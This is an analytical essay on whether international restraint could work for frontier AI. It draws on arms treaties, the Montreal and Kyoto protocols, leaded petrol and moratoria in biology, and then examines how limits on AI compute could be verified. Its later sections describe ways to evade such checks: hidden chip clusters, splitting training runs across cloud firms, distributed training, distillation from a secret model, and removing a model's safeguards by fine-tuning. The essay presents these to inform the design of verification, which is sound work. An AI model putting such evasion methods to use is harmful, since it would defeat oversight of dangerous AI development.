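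A finding of no measurable effect is therefore weaker than the blunt titles suggest. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many of these treaties either haven't worked or haven't been studied rigorously enough. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty, New START and the limits on missile defences. That makes it a poor guide to what an agreement between the United States and China might achieve.

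Governments choose whether to join these treaties, which makes their effects hard to measure, as it did with nuclear weapons. The review linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will suffer little for breaking them. But every country except the United States has ratified that convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare its members with. It is also unclear whether enforcement makes treaties work better or whether governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

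The result for enforcement nonetheless fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which breaking a promise must carry a penalty. Trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties, perhaps because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Arms agreements between two rivals rest on a similar threat. Egel and Vaynman note that when one side violates a treaty, the other usually punishes it by violating the treaty too or, more commonly, by withdrawing. This threat is useful only to a country that can detect the violation in time, so inspections could be essential to an arms treaty even if transparency alone doesn't make treaties work.

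The review offers some encouragement to people who want an AI agreement among a small group of countries. Treaties with fewer negotiating parties tended to have larger effects, and Poirier puts the most effective size at fewer than about five countries. He suggests that small groups may be more committed or like-minded. The review also found the largest effects when researchers measured them at signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when treaties came into legal force. Hoffman and Poirier think this shows the influence of negotiations, which bring officials together and attract public attention. It might also mean that governments sign treaties when they have already decided to change course.

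### Luck and survivorship

The long period without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is very low. If the risk had been 0.1% a year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear attack would have been 92%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 3% about 8%. The record is some evidence against a risk of 3%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%. This difference matters because over the next hundred years, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10%, and 1% a year to about 63%.

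Near-misses provide a little evidence of how likely nuclear war was. Historians know of many more false alarms and lost bombs than officials admitted at the time, which suggests that the risk was higher than the absence of nuclear war implies. But Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm can support two opposite conclusions. Perhaps the world survived because one sensible man happened to be on duty, or perhaps his superiors would also have doubted a warning of only five missiles. We can't test what would have happened with a different officer.

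A record without disasters is also harder to interpret when the disaster would have left nobody to study it. If a thousand planets each had a 1% chance per year of a war that kills everyone, about 440 would still have historians after 81 years, and all of those historians would find no such war in their past. Historians on much safer planets would find the same. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount their own survival as evidence. The problem is limited for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave people who could record them, and nobody has recorded one since 1945. It is more serious for AI, because some of the people who fear AI most think a disaster could kill everyone.

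The weapons that countries agreed to ban were also ones of limited use to them. Gas can blow back on the troops who release it, disease can spread to the side that uses it, and a modern army can fight without either. Success in banning them is therefore weak evidence that countries would give up a technology their generals think will win wars. The INF Treaty is better evidence for restraint, because the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 working missiles that both had considered worth a great deal of money and political trouble. But each could still destroy the other without them. A country that gave up the most capable AI would have no such reassurance unless it knew that its rivals had done the same.

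## What limits on civilian technology show

Refrigerators and cars are useful to almost everyone, so limits on the chemicals that made them cheap or powerful are a harder test of restraint than bans on weapons that armies could mostly do without.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first only reduced CFCs and later banned them. Rich countries had largely stopped making them by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010.

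### Treaties that enforce themselves

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating.

An invented example shows how hard this is. Suppose 100 countries can each cut a pollutant at a cost of 3.5, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country. If all of them cut, each has a net gain of 96.5. But a treaty can keep at most four members. With four, each member has a net gain of 0.5, and none will leave, because the other three would then get only 3 each from cutting and would stop too. With five, each member would have a net gain of 1.5, but a member that left would gain 4, because the remaining four would keep cutting.

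Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that this lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.05 for every member. Without this penalty, joining would leave a country 2.5 worse off, so joining becomes worthwhile once more than 50 others have joined. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *Earth stewardship* cites the Montreal Protocol as a real case in which the threat of trade restrictions helped bring about this kind of cooperation.

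The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members in CFCs and products that contained them. As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank until they had little choice but to join too, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India, which had planned to make more CFCs, held out at first. It joined in 1992, after rich countries set up a fund to pay for poorer ones to switch. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough.

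The treaty also had an easy problem to solve. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. At those figures, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to make up for the one they lost.

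Some economists have concluded that the treaty merely wrote down what governments would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. Both views could be partly right, since the United States had reason to act alone but India did not.

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances controlled by the protocol. In 2022 a United Nations panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese officials acted against illegal producers.

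### Why Kyoto failed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Barrett writes that a climate treaty has to simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. China and India joined, but the treaty didn't require them to cut emissions. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and its economy had shrunk so much that its emissions in 2005 were 29% below that level. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it, and Canada later withdrew.

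The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was almost useless. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Barrett contrasts this with a 2003 steel dispute, in which the United States dropped illegal tariffs because the European Union was about to tax American exports such as Florida's citrus fruit.

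The Kyoto Protocol might have failed even with tougher penalties. In the 1990s nothing could replace coal, oil and gas at a similar price, and most of the benefit of any country's emissions cuts went to other countries. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concluded that the United States would not adopt a climate treaty until the expected benefits looked much better relative to the costs. In a reply, Daniel Magraw objected that governments may have other motives, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide.

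CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. According to a 2007 study that Barrett cites, the Montreal Protocol had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 24 billion tonnes in 1997 to about 38 billion in 2025. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The European Union has nevertheless cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, and cheap solar and wind power are now replacing some of the fossil fuels used to generate electricity, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

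### Leaded petrol

A cheap substitute doesn't always prevent the use of a harmful technology. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power. Ethanol also worked, but anyone could make it, whereas General Motors could patent the use of lead.

Public health experts objected to leaded petrol before it was widely on sale. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that no one would notice until almost every driver was using leaded petrol.

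A government committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. It asked for further research, but the industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years. Independent evidence of widespread contamination began to build up in the 1960s. The United States started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

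In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or almost three points per person. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending the fuel's use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Both figures come from models rather than counts, but the harm would be enormous even if the true figures were much lower.

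The makers' interests help explain why CFCs disappeared so much faster than leaded petrol. CFC producers could sell the replacements, while the companies that made the lead additive would have lost their business. In 2010 Innospec, a British maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it.

### Three valuable technologies

Leaded petrol spread because nobody stopped it in time, but people have also held back technologies that might have saved many lives. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, looks for what it calls resisted temptations. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. The group has studied three cases, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives its rough estimates of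 what people gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, legislators and safety regulators |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards and drug companies |

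Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also blocked the small experiments that could help test its safety. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a test flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The team ended the project in 2024. The opponents do have reason to worry, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such methods could have a wide range of unintended consequences.

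Opposition to nuclear power grew from local protests into national movements. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided on a final phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules have made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity lowered the cost of new plants by a roughly constant percentage. When construction slowed, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

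In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. But the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines without one. Researchers rarely run these trials, partly because of outrage over past unethical experiments, and medical research ethics boards have been cautious about challenge trials.

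AI Impacts doubts that all three cases show people resisting a strong temptation. The benefits to society were huge, but it is unclear who could have profited from them. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have sold many more doses, because demand was not changing quickly. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which power companies can't charge for. The group says the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its conclusions. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

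### Scientists who held back

Scientists sometimes pause risky research before governments ask them to. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, when no accidents had followed.

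This restraint required little sacrifice, since most of the experiments resumed within a year or two, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. It also covered only laboratory safety. The meeting excluded biological weapons from its discussions, although the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was starting to use the same methods in its secret weapons programme.

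Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that later generations can inherit, has strained scientists' restraint more. A UNESCO panel called for a halt to it in 2015 (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists who commented condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

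One researcher broke the norm against editing babies, but few people treated his experiment as permission to do the same. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists proposed that governments forbid heritable genome editing for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it.

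Commercial pressure has since grown. Last year three start-ups were considering embryo editing, according to Undark (2026), though one, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reported in September that its co-founder, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics in New York, which hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned trials in Honduras, where it could avoid American rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

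Embryo editing is also improving. In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported altering human embryos by base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The researchers didn't intend the embryos for pregnancy. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, notes that the method avoided the large chromosomal damage common with older methods, but that it could still change the wrong parts of the DNA or edit only some of an embryo's cells.

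Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want everyone to wait at least ten more years, partly because they see little medical need. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Testing makes the ban easier to accept, but it would not help parents who wanted to enhance a child, and they may be the larger market.

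Scientists have gone further with mirror life, opposing its creation before anyone can make it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops.

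In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror cells unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Several of the 38 had once hoped to make them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells as late as 2019. Since the *Science* article, several American funders have refused to support research that aims to create them.

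People seem to be heeding the warning so far. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed in November that mirror life didn't exist and might be 10 to 30 years away. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reported that an American nonprofit and a Chinese arms control association had jointly said nobody should ever create it. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, but in February Ireland found no sign that major scientific bodies would adopt one.

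Scientists have lost little by stopping work toward mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that single mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but that chemists could probably produce enough of them without the bacteria. Deciding where work on the molecules should end is harder. The main dispute is over mirror ribosomes, which would build a mirror cell's proteins. They could make useful molecules in a test tube, but they would also bring a living mirror cell closer. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that the biochemist David Perrin even doubts that mirror bacteria would be very dangerous, because some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals.

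### When restraint succeeds, and when it does harm

Restraint was easiest where people could get most of the benefit another way. Frontier AI has no such substitute, because its appeal is that one system can do many kinds of work. But substitutes may exist for particular uses. A hospital that wants to read scans, for example, doesn't need a model that can also write malicious software.

Having few producers makes a technology easier to limit only if those producers can accept the limits. CFC makers could, but the makers of leaded petrol defended their product for decades. AI companies are also few, and limits would take away their main source of future profit, so in this respect they look more like the leaded petrol companies, unless safer AI turns out to be what customers will pay for.

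Accidents can change policy quickly when people can see the harm and its cause. The five deaths in New Jersey stopped sales of leaded petrol for a time, whereas slow poisoning from exhaust fumes did not. But people don't always draw the most useful lesson. AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end.

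Professional norms work best before a field has grown large. AI Impacts points out that many researchers have already built careers in AI, so a taboo like the one on geoengineering research may come too late. Mirror life, by contrast, had few researchers and no customers when its scientists changed their minds about pursuing it.

Regulators can be a stronger barrier, partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Suppose a treatment has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 100 people. Approving it would save a net 890 lives on average, but an official who would get the blame for any deaths and little credit for lives saved is safer refusing it.

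That bias would be valuable if a single mistake could kill millions. Otherwise it can cause deaths, as it may have done in the pandemic. Replacing nuclear power with coal can also cause deaths. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

A cautious AI regulator could block the wrong things. Limits on building nuclear plants also slowed the development of better ones, but AI Impacts is unsure the same would hold for AI, since a company might be able to develop a dangerous system while selling very little. A regulator that controlled only sales could then keep a useful medical AI from patients without slowing the most dangerous development work.

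## Whether limits on AI could be checked

A government can send inspectors into a company in its own country because the company has to obey its laws. To find out what a rival state is doing with AI, it has to rely on spies, satellites and whatever the rival agrees to show. Thorough inspections could let each side prove that it was keeping its word, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

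Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they weaken the inspected country. An inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also sees how well the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

### When a deal can do without inspections

In their model, state A wants to stop state B from building a new weapon. It offers B better terms in their other disputes for as long as B holds back. If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on its own intelligence, and a deal is possible only if

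δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- δ is the value of a benefit that arrives next period, as a fraction of its value now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A's intelligence detects a period of secret work.
- k is what that work costs B.
- S is the total that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward.
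- G is what B gains from having the weapon, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat: B spends k now for a chance λ of gaining G next period. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating. The reward ends if the work succeeds, because the weapon then becomes public, or if the work fails and A detects it.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 6. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.44. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.18 + 1.62τ. The deal holds if τ, the chance of detection per period, is at least 0.26/1.62, or about 16%, which is a modest requirement. At that detection rate, if B kept cheating, it would have about a 41% chance of getting the weapon before A noticed, but its expected loss would still be large enough that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile.

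The required chance of detection rises quickly as the weapon becomes easier to build. If λ is 0.2 and nothing else changes, A needs a 43% chance. If λ stays at 0.1 but G rises to 8, A needs 27%. These results are discouraging for AI, because a team might improve an AI model within weeks, a large lead might bring great power, and outsiders can't see software. The calculation also depends on both governments knowing all these values, but in practice each could misjudge how tempted the other was.

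Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but a deal also requires that what A learns not help it so much that it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone would not stop them, because A would see any cheating almost at once.

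### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings suggest that he feared for his own safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would therefore have shown them how to find and attack him. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons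 that Iraq no longer had.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had, which the minister for the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

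The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they limited missiles in 1972, when better satellites let each side count the other's. The INF Treaty banned missiles that were small and mobile, so satellites weren't enough to check compliance. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. Both sides settled for less access, and for a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

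The documents clearly show that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but they are weaker evidence that the governments would have agreed without that worry. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s because their politics had changed, even though those limits needed no inspectors. Vaynman (2026) argues in a later book that political change can also help, because uncertainty about a rival after a change of leader or during unrest can give governments a reason to make a deal.

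A neutral inspectorate might ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But each side would have to trust it to report cheating and keep other secrets, and the infiltration of inspections in Iraq gave governments a reason to doubt that.

### Which technologies are hardest to control

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Governments need closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, and an inspector of something used everywhere sees many other secrets. Some technologies changed over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in total.

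| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970 and early satellites. Governments agreed limits on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Governments agreed many limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases. Governments agreed limits on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. |

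A technology's peaceful and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads with the same rockets. By the 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos, and nobody could mistake them for spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the 1972 limits possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both probably mattered. Satellite technology, however, became harder to classify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

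Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone", the group of technologies with many uses that are hard to tell apart. They forecast that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges, but AI isn't among the 24 technologies they studied, which are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Five cases are also few to generalise from. Their reasoning is still sound for an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, because inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of systems that banks, hospitals and armies all use.

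An agreement could avoid that problem by limiting all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Nobody would have had to distinguish civilian lorries from military ones, but the ban would have badly damaged the civilian economy. A limit on training would do less harm because people could keep using the AI they already had, though they would lose, or wait longer for, any benefits of better systems.

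### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

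Koopmanschap and Barten think existing chips would be much harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the limit. Proposed agreements would ban training runs above a certain number of operations, the individual calculations chips perform. Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The table shows roughly how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits if each chip were an Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, and performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

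| Chips | What an observer could see | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that uses about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

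Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore be fairly easy to check today, and a limit of 10²⁴ very hard. Concealment makes checking harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips.

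*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on spotting rogue data centres. If tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began, and any still hidden would slowly wear out. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Even if the amount needed fell only threefold a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations now would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The limit would have to fall by the same amount to keep that ability out of reach, and satellites can help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations but not one of 10²⁴.

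### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. Features inside the chips could record what they run. Devices on the network cables could capture the data that passes between chips. Power meters could show how hard the chips are working, while inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on secure computers to see whether they get the same result. The remaining three methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and spying.

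Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and the work it declares for one month accounts for only 80% of the computation its power use implies. The missing 20% is equivalent to 2,000 chips working all month, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is twice the strictest proposed limit, so the inspectors would want an explanation.

Baker and colleagues think that any of the six methods could confirm compliance if fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been properly tested, and states could probably evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblowing needs no new technology. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. But fear can make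 those chances much smaller, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

The transparency–security trade-off also applies to data centre inspections. An inspector with full access could steal the model and give a rival country the technology the two are competing over. Inspectors therefore need an equivalent of the INF sensor, which reveals one fact and hides the rest. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a related device that measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They point out that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system is dangerous, because researchers can't yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to convince one another. This is a serious objection to an agreement about what models can do, but a weaker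 one to a limit on computing power, because instruments can measure power use and the number of chips.

Each side would also suspect the measuring equipment, because a processor made by one country might contain a hidden flaw that let its makers falsify the results or spy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need ways to test whether the record matched what the data centre had declared.

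In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods of monitoring and controlling chips by how ready they are. Governments can already use billing records, power monitoring and visits by inspectors. The methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips and mathematical proof of how a company trained a model, are the least developed. Ansari doesn't think the protections have to be perfect. A state with a good laboratory could defeat the security of a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. It would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find later, as in nuclear inspections. A flaw hidden in the design would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

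Other proposals would let officials stop the chips as well as watch them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines chip registries, licences and hardware that halts after a set amount of work. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Countries that import their chips have good reason to refuse such controls, since a foreign government could use them to cripple their data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce that danger, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

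### Smuggled chips and copied models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the best chips, although some buyers evade them by routing chips through third countries. Researchers can detect some of this smuggling in trade data.

The controls include no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or to spot such resales. Smuggling therefore shows what happens when governments ban sales without tracking the goods, but it is weaker evidence of how well tracking would work. Tracking would have to miss very few chips. If only 0.1% of 20.2 million went missing, smugglers would have about 20,000, enough for twenty clusters that satellites would probably overlook. An agreement might also make smuggling more profitable by making untracked chips scarce.

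A trained model is a computer file, so it is much easier to smuggle than a chip. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Ansari reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading models. An agreement that took a year to negotiate would therefore probably come too late to stop anyone from getting the abilities of today's public models.

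A working limit on training could slow the development of new open-weight models, because the companies that make the leading ones also need large numbers of chips. Those companies would then have to look for other ways to improve their models. A model can give better answers if it does more computing each time someone uses it, which a limit on training wouldn't cover. A developer could also train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that appeared to comply.

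Developers might also spread training across many small sites. Ansari describes start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. In one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which would make the training harder to recognise from network traffic. Researchers don't know whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. A developer could also cheat without new methods by splitting a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations into 58 pieces among several cloud companies. Each piece would be small enough to avoid attention unless the companies compared their records.

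Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI might help a cheating state defeat the checks. AI can help inspectors too, as it helps people who defend computer networks, but a state that broke the agreement might have a better model than the inspectors.

### From warning to treaty

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came 24 years later, in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed 13 years later, and rich countries took nine more years to stop making most CFCs.

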